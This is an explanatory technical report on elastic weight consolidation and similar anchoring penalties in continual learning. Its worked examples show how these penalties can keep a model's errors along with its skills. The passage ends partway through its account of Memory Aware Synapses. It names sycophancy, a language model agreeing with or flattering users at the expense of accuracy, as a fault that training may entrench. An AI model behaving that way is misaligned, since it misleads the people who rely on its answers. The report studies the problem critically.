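# Elastic weight consolidation and similar penalties: why they preserve a model's faults along with its virtues

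## What is elastic weight consolidation, and what was it made to do?

Elastic weight consolidation (EWC) is a method for training a neural network on one task after another without destroying what it learned earlier. Kirkpatrick, Pascanu and colleagues at the AI company DeepMind introduced it in *Overcoming catastrophic forgetting in neural networks* (2016). EWC adds a term to the training loss, the number that training drives down. The term grows as the network's parameters, the adjustable numbers inside it, move away from their values at the end of the earlier training. Such a term is an anchoring penalty, and the earlier network, with its parameters fixed, is the anchor model.

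The method is still in use. Van de Ven (2025), in *On the Computation of the Fisher Information in Continual Learning*, describes it as a baseline in a large proportion of continual learning studies. Liu and Chang (2026), in *Elastic Weight Consolidation Done Right for Continual Learning*, list recent uses in image classification, object detection and instruction tuning (training a model on requests paired with suitable answers), but say its results are consistently worse than desired.

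### Catastrophic forgetting

Continual learning is the study of how models can learn new tasks in sequence without losing the old ones. A network trained on several tasks at once, with the data shuffled together, can usually learn them all. When the data arrive one task at a time, the loss measures performance only on the new task, so a training step that lowers it may ruin performance on the old ones. Researchers call this catastrophic forgetting.

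The standard demonstration, usually called *permuted MNIST*, uses MNIST, a collection of small images of handwritten digits. The experimenter picks one random rearrangement of the pixels and applies it to every image. The shuffled digits look like noise to a person, but they are exactly as hard as the originals for a network whose design ignores which pixels are neighbours. The network needs different parameters for each rearrangement, so each one makes a new task of equal difficulty.

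*Orthogonal Gradient Descent for Continual Learning* (2019) reports results for a network that learned five such tasks in a row by stochastic gradient descent (SGD), the plain method of taking small steps downhill on the loss. After the fifth task, the network correctly read 92.4% of the digits in that task, 87.7% in the fourth, 79.9% in the third, 77.6% in the second and 60.6% in the first.

One remedy is to keep the old data and mix it into the new training. That works well, but the amount of stored data grows with the number of tasks, and privacy rules may forbid keeping it. EWC needs no old examples once the old task is over, and instead keeps two numbers for each parameter.

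### The loss and the procedure

Call the old task A and the new one B. While the network learns B, EWC minimises

$$L(\theta) = L_B(\theta) + \frac{\lambda}{2} \sum_i F_i \, (\theta_i - \theta^A_i)^2$$

Here $\theta$ is the full set of parameters and $\theta_i$ is one of them. $L_B(\theta)$ is the ordinary loss on the new task. $\theta^A_i$ is the value of parameter $i$ when training on A ended, so the bracket measures how far the parameter has moved since. $F_i$ is the parameter's importance weight, which sets how strongly the penalty resists that movement. The penalty strength, $\lambda$, scales the whole penalty relative to the new loss.

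The developer first trains the network on A and stores the finished parameters, then runs data from A (the reference data) through the trained network to compute an importance weight for each parameter. EWC uses the parameter's Fisher information as this weight, an average squared gradient that measures how much the network's outputs shift when the parameter changes slightly. The developer can then discard the data from A. Training on B starts from the stored parameters, and at every step the penalty pulls each parameter back towards its stored value with a force of $\lambda F_i (\theta_i - \theta^A_i)$.

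Kirkpatrick and colleagues compare the penalty to a spring on each parameter, stiff for some and slack for others; hence "elastic". A small calculation shows what the stiffness does. Suppose that a parameter stood at 1 after task A, and that task B alone would draw it to 3 along a simple quadratic loss with curvature 1. With the penalty in place it comes to rest at the weighted average

$$\theta_i = \frac{3 + \lambda F_i \cdot 1}{1 + \lambda F_i}$$

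If $\lambda F_i$ is 9, the parameter hardly moves, stopping at 1.2. If $\lambda F_i$ is 0.1, it moves to about 2.8, nearly as far as training on the new task alone would move it.

The method doesn't set a value for $\lambda$, so developers find one by trial. Kirkpatrick and colleagues used 400 in their video game experiments, while a later replication on digits used 10,000 or 20,000. Part of the difference comes from the importance weights. Van de Ven found that the best $\lambda$ can shift by orders of magnitude depending on how a programmer computes the Fisher information.

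### Two justifications

Kirkpatrick and colleagues took the idea from neuroscience. When a mouse learns a skill, some of the connections between its neurons strengthen, and the small protrusions that carry them swell. They stay swollen for months while the mouse learns other tasks, and if experimenters selectively erase them, the mouse loses the skill. EWC imitates this by making the connections that matter most to the old task harder to change.

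The penalty can help only if a good solution to task B exists near the one already found for task A. The paper argues that one probably does, because a large network has far more parameters than it needs and many different settings of them give the same performance. This argument is plausible but not a proof, and it gets weaker as the network gets smaller or the number of tasks grows.

The other justification is Bayesian, and it explains the exact shape of the penalty. Huszár (2017), in *On Quadratic Penalties in Elastic Weight Consolidation*, sets it out step by step. Treat the parameters as unknown quantities, with a probability distribution that expresses which values are plausible. Before any data arrive this distribution is the prior; after the data it is the posterior. For two sets of data, $D_A$ and $D_B$, Bayes' rule gives

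$$\log p(\theta \mid D_A, D_B) = \log p(D_B \mid \theta) + \log p(\theta \mid D_A) - \log p(D_B \mid D_A)$$

The last term does not depend on $\theta$, so training can ignore it. The first term on the right is the loss on task B with its sign reversed. The middle term is the posterior from task A, which serves as the prior for task B. It contains all the information task A's data provides about $\theta$, so a network that carried this distribution forward exactly would not suffer catastrophic forgetting.

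No one can compute it exactly for a large network, so EWC approximates it by a Gaussian, the familiar bell curve in many dimensions. At the end of training on A the parameters sit at a minimum of $-\log p(\theta \mid D_A)$. The slope there is zero, and close to that point the function looks like a bowl:

$$-\log p(\theta \mid D_A) \approx \tfrac{1}{2} (\theta - \theta^A)^\top H \, (\theta - \theta^A) + \text{constant}$$

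$H$ is the matrix of second derivatives, which records how steeply the bowl rises in each direction. It has an entry for every pair of parameters, far too many to store. EWC therefore replaces $H$ with the Fisher information multiplied by the number of old examples. It keeps only the diagonal, one entry per parameter, and drops all interactions between parameters. Finally, it replaces the number of examples with the adjustable $\lambda$, which gives the penalty in the EWC loss.

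On this reading, the penalty is an easily computed approximation of the old task's loss, and minimising the sum approximates training on both tasks at once. *Provable Continual Learning via Sketched Jacobian Approximations* (Heckel, 2021) shows that for a model linear in its parameters, with a squared-error loss, a penalty that keeps the full matrix gives exactly the same result as training on all the data together. EWC loses that guarantee when it keeps only the diagonal.

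To replace $H$ with the Fisher information, Huszár explicitly assumes that the old parameters achieve "near-perfect predictions" on task A. Huszár also points out that the version Kirkpatrick and colleagues describe, with a separate penalty for each earlier task, counts the earliest data more than once from the third task onwards. The penalty used while learning B already kept the parameters near those learned on A, so adding another penalty centred on A's parameters favours task A. Huszár corrects this by using a single penalty centred on the most recent parameters.

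### The permuted-digit experiment

In a 2017 paper in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences*, Kirkpatrick and colleagues tested EWC on images of handwritten digits with their pixels shuffled. A network with two hidden layers of 400 units was trained on three tasks in sequence, each with a different shuffle, with 20 passes through the data for each task and no return to an earlier one. Under plain SGD, accuracy on the first task fell as soon as training on the second began, and it kept falling. A uniform penalty, which gives every parameter the same importance weight, slowed this loss considerably but prevented the network from learning the second task properly. With EWC, the network learned the new tasks and retained the old ones. In a longer sequence, the error rate under EWC grew only modestly, whereas plain training with dropout, a common safeguard against overfitting, did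 not scale to more tasks.

In a 2025 replication with the same title as the original, *Overcoming catastrophic forgetting in neural networks*, Loke, Quadri and colleagues also found that EWC preserved the first task better than plain training. It also did better than a uniform penalty, though it sometimes made performance on later tasks slightly worse. Their network was less accurate than the original. They suggested that differences in tuning, architecture and computing power might explain the gap, but also wondered whether undisclosed tricks lay behind the near-perfect published curves.

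The contrast with the uniform penalty is much less well supported. In *Re-evaluating Continual Learning Scenarios*, Hsu, Liu and colleagues (2018) tuned every method with the same kind of search and averaged ten runs. The table gives each method's average accuracy over all tasks at the end of training, for ten shuffled-digit tasks and for a harder test in which the network learns the digits two at a time and must then choose among all ten.

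| Training method | Ten shuffled-digit tasks | Digits learned in pairs |
|---|---|---|
| Plain training (Adam optimiser) | 74.1% | 19.7% |
| Uniform penalty | 91.1% | 22.5% |
| EWC | 91.0% | 19.8% |
| All data together | 97.9% | 97.5% |

On shuffled digits the uniform penalty does as well as EWC, although a running version of EWC that accumulates its importance weights across tasks reached 92.5%. Heckel likewise brought a uniform penalty to within 2% of the optimum, provided he tuned its strength separately for each group of parameters. The strongest recent claim for Fisher weighting is in *Fishers for Free?* (Li, Dangel and colleagues, 2025), which reports that it worked significantly better than equal weighting on three benchmarks. Elsewhere, however, the paper describes the comparison network as having no penalty at all, so it is unclear whether Fisher weighting was compared with equal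 weighting or with no penalty.

The digit experiments are good evidence that anchoring reduces forgetting, but rather weak evidence that the particular importance weights cause the reduction. The right-hand column shows how much success depends on the test. A network that recognises only the last of five pairs of digits scores about 20%. When the experimenter names the relevant pair at test time, scores on the same digits are much higher. Van de Ven measured 99.1% with EWC and 85.4% without.

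### Right answers and old answers

Every old task in these experiments had known correct answers. For example, an image of a seven kept its label after its pixels were shuffled. The networks had also learned their tasks before the penalty was applied. Loke and colleagues reached about 95% in their preliminary tuning runs, and in the video-game experiments Kirkpatrick and colleagues applied the penalty to a game only after the agent had seen 20 million frames of it. Huszár's mathematical argument likewise assumes that the network's predictions are near-perfect.

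Under that condition, preserving performance (the answers stay right) and preserving behaviour (the answers stay as they were) amount to the same thing, and nobody running a digit experiment had much reason to separate them. They differ in the loss function, whose penalty contains the old parameters, their importance weights and $\lambda$, and grows with movement away from the old parameters whether the answers get better or worse. For example, if a network reads 95 digits in 100 correctly, the penalty holds it near the parameters that produce all 100 readings, including the five errors. That is a sensible tradeoff when so few of the readings are wrong.

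The Bayesian argument has the same limit. The old posterior is the right prior for the next task only if the old data were right. If someone had labelled every seven as a one, the posterior would give high probability to parameters that classify sevens as ones, and so would the prior for the next task.

Two faults of language models, sycophancy and miscalibration, recur throughout this report, and both are harder to spot than a mislabelled seven. Sycophancy is a model's tendency to agree with or flatter the user at the expense of accuracy. For example, a sycophantic model might correctly multiply 17 by 6 and get 102 when the question is neutral, but accept 112 when the user seems sure of it. A model is well calibrated when the confidence it states matches the share of its answers that are right. If it attaches 90% confidence to 200 answers, about 180 of them should be right. If only 120 are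 right, the model is overconfident, which is one form of miscalibration.

A developer may want to teach such a model something new without losing its existing skills, and an anchoring penalty is an obvious tool for that. The developer may also want to train away the flattery or the overconfidence while keeping everything else. In both cases, the penalty anchors training to a model whose skills and faults sit in the same parameters. What does the penalty preserve when part of the old behaviour was wrong?

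## What does the importance weight measure, and could it detect an error?

Apart from the old parameters and $\lambda$, EWC keeps only the importance weights from the old task. If the penalty treated a false answer differently from a true one, the difference would have to come from those weights.

### Two averages

For parameter $i$, the importance weight is the diagonal Fisher information:

$$F_i = \mathbb{E}_{x \sim D_A}\left[\, \mathbb{E}_{y \sim p_{\theta^A}(\cdot \mid x)}\left[\left(\frac{\partial \log p_\theta(y \mid x)}{\partial \theta_i}\Big|_{\theta = \theta^A}\right)^2\right]\right]$$

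Here $p_\theta(y \mid x)$ is the probability that a network with parameters $\theta$ gives answer $y$ to input $x$. The derivative measures how fast the logarithm of that probability changes as parameter $i$ moves away from its value in the anchor model. Each $\mathbb{E}$ is an average. The inner one is over the possible answers, weighted by the anchor model's probability for each, and the outer one is over the inputs in the reference data.

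For a digit classifier, the program takes each image and works out the squared derivative for each of the ten possible digits. It multiplies each squared derivative by the probability that the network gives that digit, adds up the ten results, and then averages these sums over all the images. The calculation doesn't use the labels, so a developer could run it on unlabelled images.

### Why correctness cannot enter

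Two cases can have the same anchor model and reference inputs but different correct answers, so that the model's most probable answer is right for every input in one case and wrong for every input in the other. The formula contains the inputs, the model's probabilities and the derivatives of those probabilities. These are identical in both cases, so every $F_i$ is too. The old parameters and $\lambda$ are also the same, so the penalty has the same value at every setting of $\theta$. No procedure that uses only these quantities can tell the two cases apart.

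Labels shaped $\theta^A$ during training. *Task2Vec* (2019), which uses Fisher information to compare machine learning tasks, explains that Fisher information depends on the trained model's predicted distribution, and that labels affect it only through the trained weights. The correctness of the labels can therefore affect the importance weights indirectly, but the importance weights add no information about which answers are wrong.

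Suppose someone swaps the labels "one" and "seven" throughout a training set. Training can then produce the original network with those two outputs swapped, and the Fisher information is the same apart from that swap. EWC would therefore penalize changes to a network that mislabels every seven exactly as strongly as changes to one that labels them correctly.

One might still hope to find a trace of the errors in $H$, the matrix of second derivatives that the Fisher information replaces in the Bayesian derivation. There is one. Kunstner, Balles and Hennig (2019), in *Limitations of the Empirical Fisher Approximation for Natural Gradient Descent*, split the curvature of a squared-error loss into two parts:

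$$\nabla^2 L(\theta) = F(\theta) + \sum_n r_n \nabla^2 f(x_n, \theta)$$

In this formula, $f(x_n, \theta)$ is the network's output for example $n$, $r_n$ is the gap between that output and the label, and $F$ is the Fisher information summed over the examples. Labels appear only in the second part. This is also true for the output functions that classifiers normally use, because the second derivative of the log-probability with respect to the network's raw output does not depend on the label. The second part disappears when the network fits every label, because the gaps are then zero. If the network makes errors, only this part of the curvature could reveal them, and EWC discards it.

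### A penalty on changed outputs

The Fisher information has a more intuitive meaning if one keeps the whole matrix and not just its diagonal. It then approximates the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a standard measure of how much one probability distribution differs from another. For the old and new outputs of a network, the KL divergence is

$$\mathrm{KL}(p_{\theta^A} \,\|\, p_\theta) = \mathbb{E}_{x \sim D_A}\left[\sum_y p_{\theta^A}(y \mid x) \, \log \frac{p_{\theta^A}(y \mid x)}{p_\theta(y \mid x)}\right]$$

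It is zero when both models give the same probabilities for every input, and positive otherwise.

To see the connection, write the change in the parameters as $v = \theta - \theta^A$ and expand the divergence in powers of $v$. The constant term is zero, because without any change the ratio inside the logarithm is one. The term proportional to $v$ is zero as well. The probabilities of all the answers must add up to one, so the gains and losses cancel in the average. The first term left is quadratic:

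$$\mathrm{KL}(p_{\theta^A} \,\|\, p_{\theta^A + v}) \approx \tfrac{1}{2}\, v^\top F v$$

*Riemannian Walk for Incremental Learning* (Chaudhry and colleagues, 2018) proves this for continual learning. *Fisher-Orthogonal Projected Natural Gradient Descent for Continual Learning* (Garg, Kolhe and colleagues, 2026) derives a training method from it. They write that a step that is small by this measure changes the output distribution only slightly, however large it is in the ordinary distance between parameters.

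With the full matrix, EWC's penalty is $\frac{\lambda}{2} v^\top F v$, or about $\lambda$ times the KL divergence. So for small changes, EWC penalizes changes to the model's outputs on the reference data. Developers of language models often do this explicitly by adding a KL divergence to the training loss. The divergence compares the old outputs with the new ones and doesn't use the correct outputs.

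### A model with one weight

For example, a model might have one weight, $w$, and answer a single yes-or-no question. Its input is always 1, so the probability of "yes" is $p = 1/(1 + e^{-w})$. After training, $w$ is about 2.2, so $p$ is about 0.9.

The derivative of the log-probability is $1 - p = 0.1$ for the answer "yes" and $-p = -0.9$ for the answer "no". The Fisher information is the average of their squares, weighted by the model's own probabilities:

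$$F = 0.9 \times 0.1^2 + 0.1 \times 0.9^2 = 0.009 + 0.081 = 0.09$$

The importance weight is $p(1 - p)$, where $p$ is the probability the model gives to "yes". If $p$ is 0.9, the weight is 0.09 whether the question is "Is 17 times 6 equal to 102?", where "yes" is right, or "Is 17 times 6 equal to 112?", where "yes" is wrong.

The penalty also doesn't depend on the direction of a change. Lowering $w$ by 1 reduces the probability of the false "yes" from 90% to 77%, which begins to repair the error. Raising $w$ by 1 increases the probability to 96%, which entrenches the error. Either change adds $0.045\lambda$ to the loss.

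The importance weight, and so the strength of the penalty, falls as the model becomes more confident, whether its answers are right or wrong. The expression $p(1-p)$ is largest, at 0.25, when the model is undecided, and falls to 0.09 at a probability of 0.9 and about 0.01 at 0.99.

That result is odd for a rule against changing outputs, because overturning a confident answer is a large change. It arises because the quadratic formula is accurate only close to the anchor model. If further training brings the model from 90% back to 50%, the true KL divergence is 0.37 and the formula gives 0.22. If the model starts from 99%, the true divergence is 0.64, but the formula gives only 0.10. The approximation therefore gets the order wrong and puts a smaller penalty on overturning the more confident answer.

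EWC protects a confident fault less strongly than the fault's effect on the outputs would suggest, which makes the fault easier to correct. But it protects confident skills just as weakly, and a developer who sees those skills fading will probably raise $\lambda$, which strengthens the penalty on all the parameters, including those behind the fault.

### What happens when labels come in

Many programs do not compute the Fisher information as defined above. They compute the empirical Fisher, which replaces the model's own answers with the labels in the dataset:

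$$\tilde{F}_i = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{n=1}^{N}\left(\frac{\partial \log p_\theta(y_n \mid x_n)}{\partial \theta_i}\Big|_{\theta = \theta^A}\right)^2$$

Despite its name, the empirical Fisher is a different quantity from the Fisher information, not an estimate of it, because its labels do not come from the model's distribution. *New insights and perspectives on the natural gradient method* (Martens, 2014) warns that the two differ in "subtle but very important ways". Kunstner and colleagues list EWC among the methods that other programmers have re-implemented with the empirical Fisher.

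If the labels are right, the empirical Fisher does respond to errors. In the one-weight model, a label of "yes" gives $0.1^2 = 0.01$ and a label of "no" gives $0.9^2 = 0.81$. But EWC protects a weight more firmly when this number is larger, so a correct label that contradicts the model strengthens the protection of the faulty weight, making its importance 81 times as large as a label that agrees with the model would.

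This happens because the gradient is squared. When the label contradicts a confident answer, the gradient is large, and in ordinary training it would move the weight and repair the error. Squaring removes the gradient's sign and keeps only its size, so a gradient that would have moved the weight away from its present value instead produces a large penalty for moving it.

Suppose "yes" is false. The developer trains the model towards "no" with the ordinary loss $-\log(1 - p)$ and an EWC penalty with $\lambda = 10$, until the gradients of the two terms cancel.

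| How the developer computes the importance weight | Importance weight | Probability of the false "yes" after the correction |
|---|---|---|
| Fisher information | 0.09 | 79% |
| Empirical Fisher, label repeats the false "yes" | 0.01 | 30% |
| Empirical Fisher, label gives the correct "no" | 0.81 | 89% |

The correction achieves almost nothing when the weights are computed with the correct label, but succeeds when they are computed with the false one. The percentages depend on $\lambda$, which a developer would normally retune for each way of computing the weights. However, retuning does not change the ratio between the weights that a single model receives for different answers. Suppose that a yes/no model gives 100 answers at 90% confidence, and 95 of them match the correct labels. The 95 right answers contribute $95 \times 0.01 = 0.95$ to the total importance, and the five errors contribute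 $5 \times 0.81 = 4.05$. The errors therefore supply 81% of the importance, compared with 5% if the weights were computed with the Fisher information.

With the empirical Fisher, how strongly the penalty protects a fault depends on the labels used to compute the importance weights. Developers usually use the labels that trained the anchor model. If those labels taught the model the fault, they agree with its output, and the penalty protects the fault only weakly. The importance weights are large where training failed to fit a label or where someone has since corrected the labels. Correcting the old labels before computing the importance weights therefore makes the known errors harder to remove.

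The two measures can also coincide. Imagine many questions that the one-weight model cannot tell apart, and let $q$ be the share of them whose label is "yes". Then

$$\tilde{F} - F = (q - p)(1 - 2p)$$

The difference is zero when $q = p$, meaning the model's confidence matches the frequency of the labels, and also when the model is undecided. When the model is overconfident in "yes", the empirical Fisher is the larger of the two, so the protection it gives grows with the miscalibration.

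For networks in general, Kunstner and colleagues give two conditions under which the measures converge. The model must be able to represent the true distribution of answers, and there must be enough data to find the parameters that do so. Good accuracy doesn't guarantee that either condition holds. In their logistic regression examples, models that violated the first condition classified at least 85% of cases correctly, while the model that met it classified 73% correctly. The second condition is hard to meet with large networks because they can fit their training labels almost perfectly. When they do, the individual gradients shrink to nearly zero, and so does the empirical Fisher, even where the loss still curves.

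Noise can also make an importance weight large. In *Affect and Effect*, Peire, Li and Schuller (2026) studied EWC in a network that classified EEG recordings by the person's emotion. They note that the empirical Fisher for a parameter equals the variance of its gradient plus the square of the gradient's mean. A large value may therefore come from a consistent signal or from noisy examples whose gradients have opposite signs. In noisy data, the penalty may protect parameters that respond mainly to artefacts.

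### Which version do people use, and does it matter?

Van de Ven compared five ways of computing the importance weights. The most faithful averages over every possible answer for every old input. Another reduces computation by doing this for only 500 inputs. A third samples one answer per input from the model's predictions, which gives a noisy but unbiased estimate of the Fisher information. The remaining two use the labels. One is the ordinary empirical Fisher, and the other is a shortcut that adds up the gradients of a batch of examples before squaring.

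The shortcut is probably the most common version in continual learning research, because standard software makes batch totals easy to obtain and individual gradients awkward. It changes the number into a measure of how far the model's confidence differs, on average, from the labels in a batch. Take a batch of ten examples for the one-weight model at 90% confidence. If nine labels are "yes" and one is "no", the gradients are nine times 0.1 and once $-0.9$. They add up to zero, so the weight gets no protection from this batch. If all ten labels are "no", the total is $-9$ and its square is 81, so the weight gets strong protection.

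On handwritten digits, all five versions reached about the same accuracy once van de Ven had tuned $\lambda$ for each. He then tested them on CIFAR-10, a collection of small colour photographs in ten classes, which the network learned two classes at a time. The figures are averages over 30 runs.

| Importance weights on CIFAR-10 | Final accuracy | Training time |
|---|---|---|
| Fisher information, all old inputs | 84.9% | 972 s |
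| Fisher information, 500 inputs | 84.6% | 668 s |
| One sampled answer per input | 83.8% | 817 s |
| Empirical Fisher | 83.3% | 817 s |
| Empirical Fisher, batch totals | 83.4% | 667 s |
| No penalty | 69.5% | 627 s |

Van de Ven concludes that researchers should compute the Fisher information exactly, using fewer inputs if necessary. This is reasonable, since the exact computation on 500 inputs takes hardly more time than the batch shortcut. The evidence that it improves accuracy is less firm. The exact version leads the empirical one by 1.6 points, with standard errors of 0.65 and 0.77. If the runs are independent, that lead is only about 1.6 times the uncertainty in the difference. Li and colleagues, by contrast, reused the running totals of squared gradients that many training programs already keep, and these did slightly better than the Fisher information in all three of their tests.

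Both comparisons measure how well a network retains tasks with correct labels. A difference of a point or two in accuracy does not show whether the penalty has made the remaining errors easier or harder to correct. The choice of formula matters far more for correcting errors than the accuracy tables suggest, as the 81-fold ratio in the one-weight model indicates.

Liu and Chang approach the matter from confidence. They write the importance of a weight in the network's last layer, for class $k$, as the average of

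$$(p_k - y_k)^2 \left(\frac{\partial z_k}{\partial w_k}\right)^2$$

where $z_k$ is the raw score for the class, $p_k$ its probability, and $y_k$ is 1 for the labelled class and 0 for the others. When the network confidently gives the labelled answer, $p_k$ is close to $y_k$ for every class, and all the importance weights shrink towards zero. The network then has almost no protection for what it knows best. Liu and Chang call this gradient vanishing and regard it as the main cause of EWC's poor results.

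They call their quantity the Fisher information, but it is the empirical Fisher because it uses labels. In the one-weight model at 99% confidence, the Fisher information is 0.0099, while the empirical Fisher with an agreeing label is 0.0001, about a hundred times smaller. Both approach zero as confidence grows, the empirical Fisher much faster. Their code also builds on PyCIL, which van de Ven lists among the software libraries that use batch totals, so that shortcut may also distort their EWC baseline.

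They propose flipping the sign of every raw score while computing the importance weights, which they call logits reversal. This turns high probabilities into low ones, so an answer that agrees with its label produces a large gradient. In one test on a 100-class subset of the ImageNet photograph collection, a network learned 50 classes and then ten further groups of five. Its final accuracy was 5.8% with ordinary EWC and 58.9% with the reversal. They also trained a model that handles both images and text on four tasks in turn. With ordinary EWC, the model had lost 91% of its gain on the second task by the end, compared with 27% with the reversal. It learned the last task equally well either way.

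In the one-weight model, the reversal swaps the two empirical values, so a label that agrees with the model's answer now gives 0.81 and one that contradicts it gives 0.01. With correct labels, right answers get strong protection and a known error gets hardly any. The correction in the earlier table would bring the false "yes" down to 30%. Liu and Chang present the method as a cure for forgetting and make no claim about errors, and the exact swap holds only for two answers. With more classes, the reversed probability concentrates on whichever class had the lowest score, and a mistaken example can still produce large importance weights. Even with two answers, if the labels repeat the fault, the reversal gives that fault the strongest protection.

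### Changes that the weights miss

The KL argument applies to the full Fisher matrix, whereas EWC keeps only the diagonal. If the single weight is split into two, so that the probability of "yes" depends on $w_1 + w_2$, all four entries of the Fisher matrix are 0.09. If training raises $w_1$ by 1 and lowers $w_2$ by 1, the output does not change and the full penalty is zero. If it lowers both by 1, the probability of "yes" falls from 90% to 55% and the full penalty is $0.18\lambda$. The diagonal penalty is $0.09\lambda$ in both cases, so it cannot distinguish a change that has no effect on the output from one that nearly makes "no" the more likely answer.

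Researchers have proposed richer approximations. For instance, *Avoid Catastrophic Forgetting with Rank-1 Fisher from Diffusion Models* (2025) replaces the diagonal with a matrix built from a single direction in parameter space. Its analysis found that this matrix is a good fit for diffusion models, a type of image generator. Such a matrix would handle the two-weight example perfectly, but it would also hold a false "yes" in place more accurately, because a better approximation preserves all the old outputs more faithfully, including the faulty ones.

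Kirkpatrick and colleagues found a related weakness in their own method. They trained an agent on a single video game, Breakout, then added random noise to its parameters and recorded its score over ten complete games. They tried noise of equal size everywhere, noise that was larger where the Fisher information was smaller, and noise only in directions where the Fisher information predicted no change in the output. The second kind lowered the score less than the first, which supports using the Fisher information as a guide to importance. But the third kind, which should have been harmless, did as much damage as the second.

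"Overcoming catastrophic forgetting in neural networks" concluded that the method is too confident that certain parameters are unimportant, and called its reliance on a single point a significant weakness. Similarly, the one-weight model at 99% confidence has tiny Fisher information, yet a large enough change to its weight still reverses the answer. Training under EWC can therefore alter old behaviour through parameters that the penalty barely constrains. This may remove some faults, but it may also remove some skills, since the changes don't specifically target faults.

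### Is the penalty just keeping the old evidence?

A defender of EWC could reply to this criticism that the importance weights were never meant to measure whether the model's answers are correct. On the Bayesian reading, the old data's evidence about those answers is already reflected in $\theta^A$, and the weights measure how precisely the data determined $\theta^A$. *Continual Learning in Neural Networks* (Aljundi, 2019) sets out this reading, in which each importance weight is one divided by the variance of the parameter. A large weight therefore marks a value that the old data determined precisely, and the defender could argue that a learner should require good evidence before changing it.

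The reply is partly right, because the penalty acts as a prior, which new data can outweigh. In the one-weight example with the Fisher information, the correction left the false "yes" at 79%. If the developer makes the correcting loss ten times as heavy, the false "yes" falls to 28%. So the penalty makes an error harder to correct, but not impossible. That added difficulty is reasonable where the old labels were accurate and plentiful.

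But the old labels show what someone recorded or rewarded, which may differ from what is true. As Peire and colleagues point out, the labels in emotion recognition are typically people's own reports of how they felt, which are prone to error. If such errors are random, they make the result less precise, and more data will help. More data won't correct a systematic bias. Suppose that the people who rated a language model's replies tended to prefer replies that agreed with them. Their ratings would then be much better evidence of what they preferred than of whether the arithmetic in a reply was correct. Because the prior stiffens in proportion to the number of old examples, ten thousand of these biased ratings would produce a prior ten times as stiff as one thousand would, centered on the same wrong answer.

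The Fisher information also doesn't reliably count evidence. For a model that predicts answers from inputs, an input without an answer carries no information about the parameters. The probabilities of all possible answers add up to one whatever the parameters are, so Bayes' rule leaves the posterior unchanged. Yet the Fisher information on that input is still 0.09 in the one-weight model, because the formula uses the model's own predictions in place of the missing answers. A developer who computes importance weights on unlabelled questions therefore strongly protects answers that no evidence supported. The Bayesian interpretation holds only if the reference inputs are the ones whose labels trained the model.

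A Bayesian who discovered that the raters favoured agreement would revise the likelihood to treat a high rating as a sign of agreement as well as accuracy. The old data would then support the flattering answers much less strongly. This revision needs a correctness signal, meaning evidence from outside the model about which answers are right. By this stage EWC has discarded the old data, and its loss has no term that would let such a signal loosen the penalty on a particular fault.

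## Do other anchoring penalties judge behaviour any better?

Some other anchoring penalties replace EWC's Fisher information with a different importance weight, and some anchor the model's outputs instead of its parameters. Each uses different information about the old behaviour, so one of them might distinguish a fault from a skill where EWC can't.

### A penalty with no importance weights

The uniform penalty from the digit experiments is the simplest member of the family:

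$$L(\theta) = L_B(\theta) + \frac{\lambda}{2} \sum_i (\theta_i - \theta^A_i)^2$$

A plain L2 penalty uses nothing from the old task except the final parameters. In the one-weight model, moving $w$ by 1 from its old value adds $\lambda/2$ to the loss, regardless of how confident the model was or whether it was right.

Li and Hoiem (2016), in *Learning without Forgetting*, tried this penalty on image classifiers. The results fell between those from freezing the shared parameters and those from using no penalty. Li and Hoiem suspect that many small parameter changes, each penalised only slightly, can add up to a large change in the outputs. If so, the uniform penalty preserves old behaviour rather weakly, skills and faults alike.

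### Credit for the fall in training loss

Synaptic Intelligence (SI), which Zenke, Poole and Ganguli (2017), in *Continual Learning Through Synaptic Intelligence*, introduced, looks more promising because labels enter its importance weights. EWC computes its weights after training on the old task, whereas SI builds them up during that training. At each step it multiplies the slope of the loss by the distance the parameter moves, which gives that parameter's contribution to the change in the loss. Adding up these contributions gives

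$$\omega_i = -\int \frac{\partial L_A}{\partial \theta_i} \, \frac{d\theta_i}{dt} \, dt, \qquad \Omega_i = \frac{\omega_i}{(\Delta_i)^2 + \xi}$$

Here $\omega_i$ is the share of the total fall in the loss due to parameter $i$, and $\Delta_i$ is the distance between its initial and final values. The small constant $\xi$ prevents division by zero. The penalty is $c \sum_i \Omega_i (\theta_i - \theta^A_i)^2$, where $c$ sets its strength.

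Suppose the one-weight model starts undecided, at $w = 0$, and learns from examples labelled "yes" until it gives "yes" a probability of 90%. The loss falls from 0.69 to 0.11 while the weight moves by 2.2, so the importance weight is $0.59 / 2.2^2$, or about 0.12. The importance weight is the same whether the "yes" labels are correct or wrong.

SI does respond when the labels disagree. If the model can't tell ten questions apart, and nine are labelled "yes" and one "no", training again takes the model to 90% on "yes", but the average loss now falls only to 0.33 and the importance weight drops to 0.08. The empirical Fisher rises from 0.01 to 0.09 because it squares the gradient. SI multiplies the gradient by the movement and keeps the sign, so an example whose loss the movement increased counts against the parameter. This uses the labels more sensibly, but it still measures agreement with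 the training signal. If raters rewarded flattery, learning to flatter lowered the loss, and SI assigns importance to the parameters responsible.

In practice, SI mostly loses even this advantage. Computing the slope over the whole dataset at every step would be too slow, so programs estimate it from the same small batch of examples that determined the step. Under plain gradient descent, the step is this estimated slope times a negative constant, so their product is proportional to the square of the estimated slope. *Theories of synaptic memory consolidation and intelligent plasticity for continual learning* (2024) describes the importance as a sum of squared weight updates. Zenke and colleagues knew that noise in the batches would inflate their estimates, and recommended a smaller $c$ to compensate.

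In the ten-question example, once the model gives "yes" a probability of 90%, the nine "yes" labels and the one "no" label balance, and the loss stops falling on average. But if training continues one example at a time, the gradient has size 0.1 in nine steps out of ten and 0.9 in the tenth. The average squared gradient is 0.09, so the parameter's credit for reducing the loss keeps growing even though the loss is no longer falling on average. That average also equals the parameter's Fisher information.

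### Sensitivity without labels

Aljundi, Babiloni and colleagues (2017), in *Memory Aware Synapses*, dropped labels on purpose. Memory Aware Synapses (MAS) runs inputs through the trained network and measures how strongly the size of its output responds to each parameter:

$$\Omega_i = \frac{1}{N} \sum_{n=1}^{N} \left| \frac{\partial \, \lVert f(x_n; \theta) \rVert^2}{\partial \theta_i} \right|$$

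In this formula, $f(x_n; \theta)$ is the network's vector of outputs for input $n$, and the double bars denote that vector's length. The penalty has the same quadratic form as EWC's. The paper distinguishes the true function from the network's learned approximation, and describes the approximation as "the target we want to preserve".

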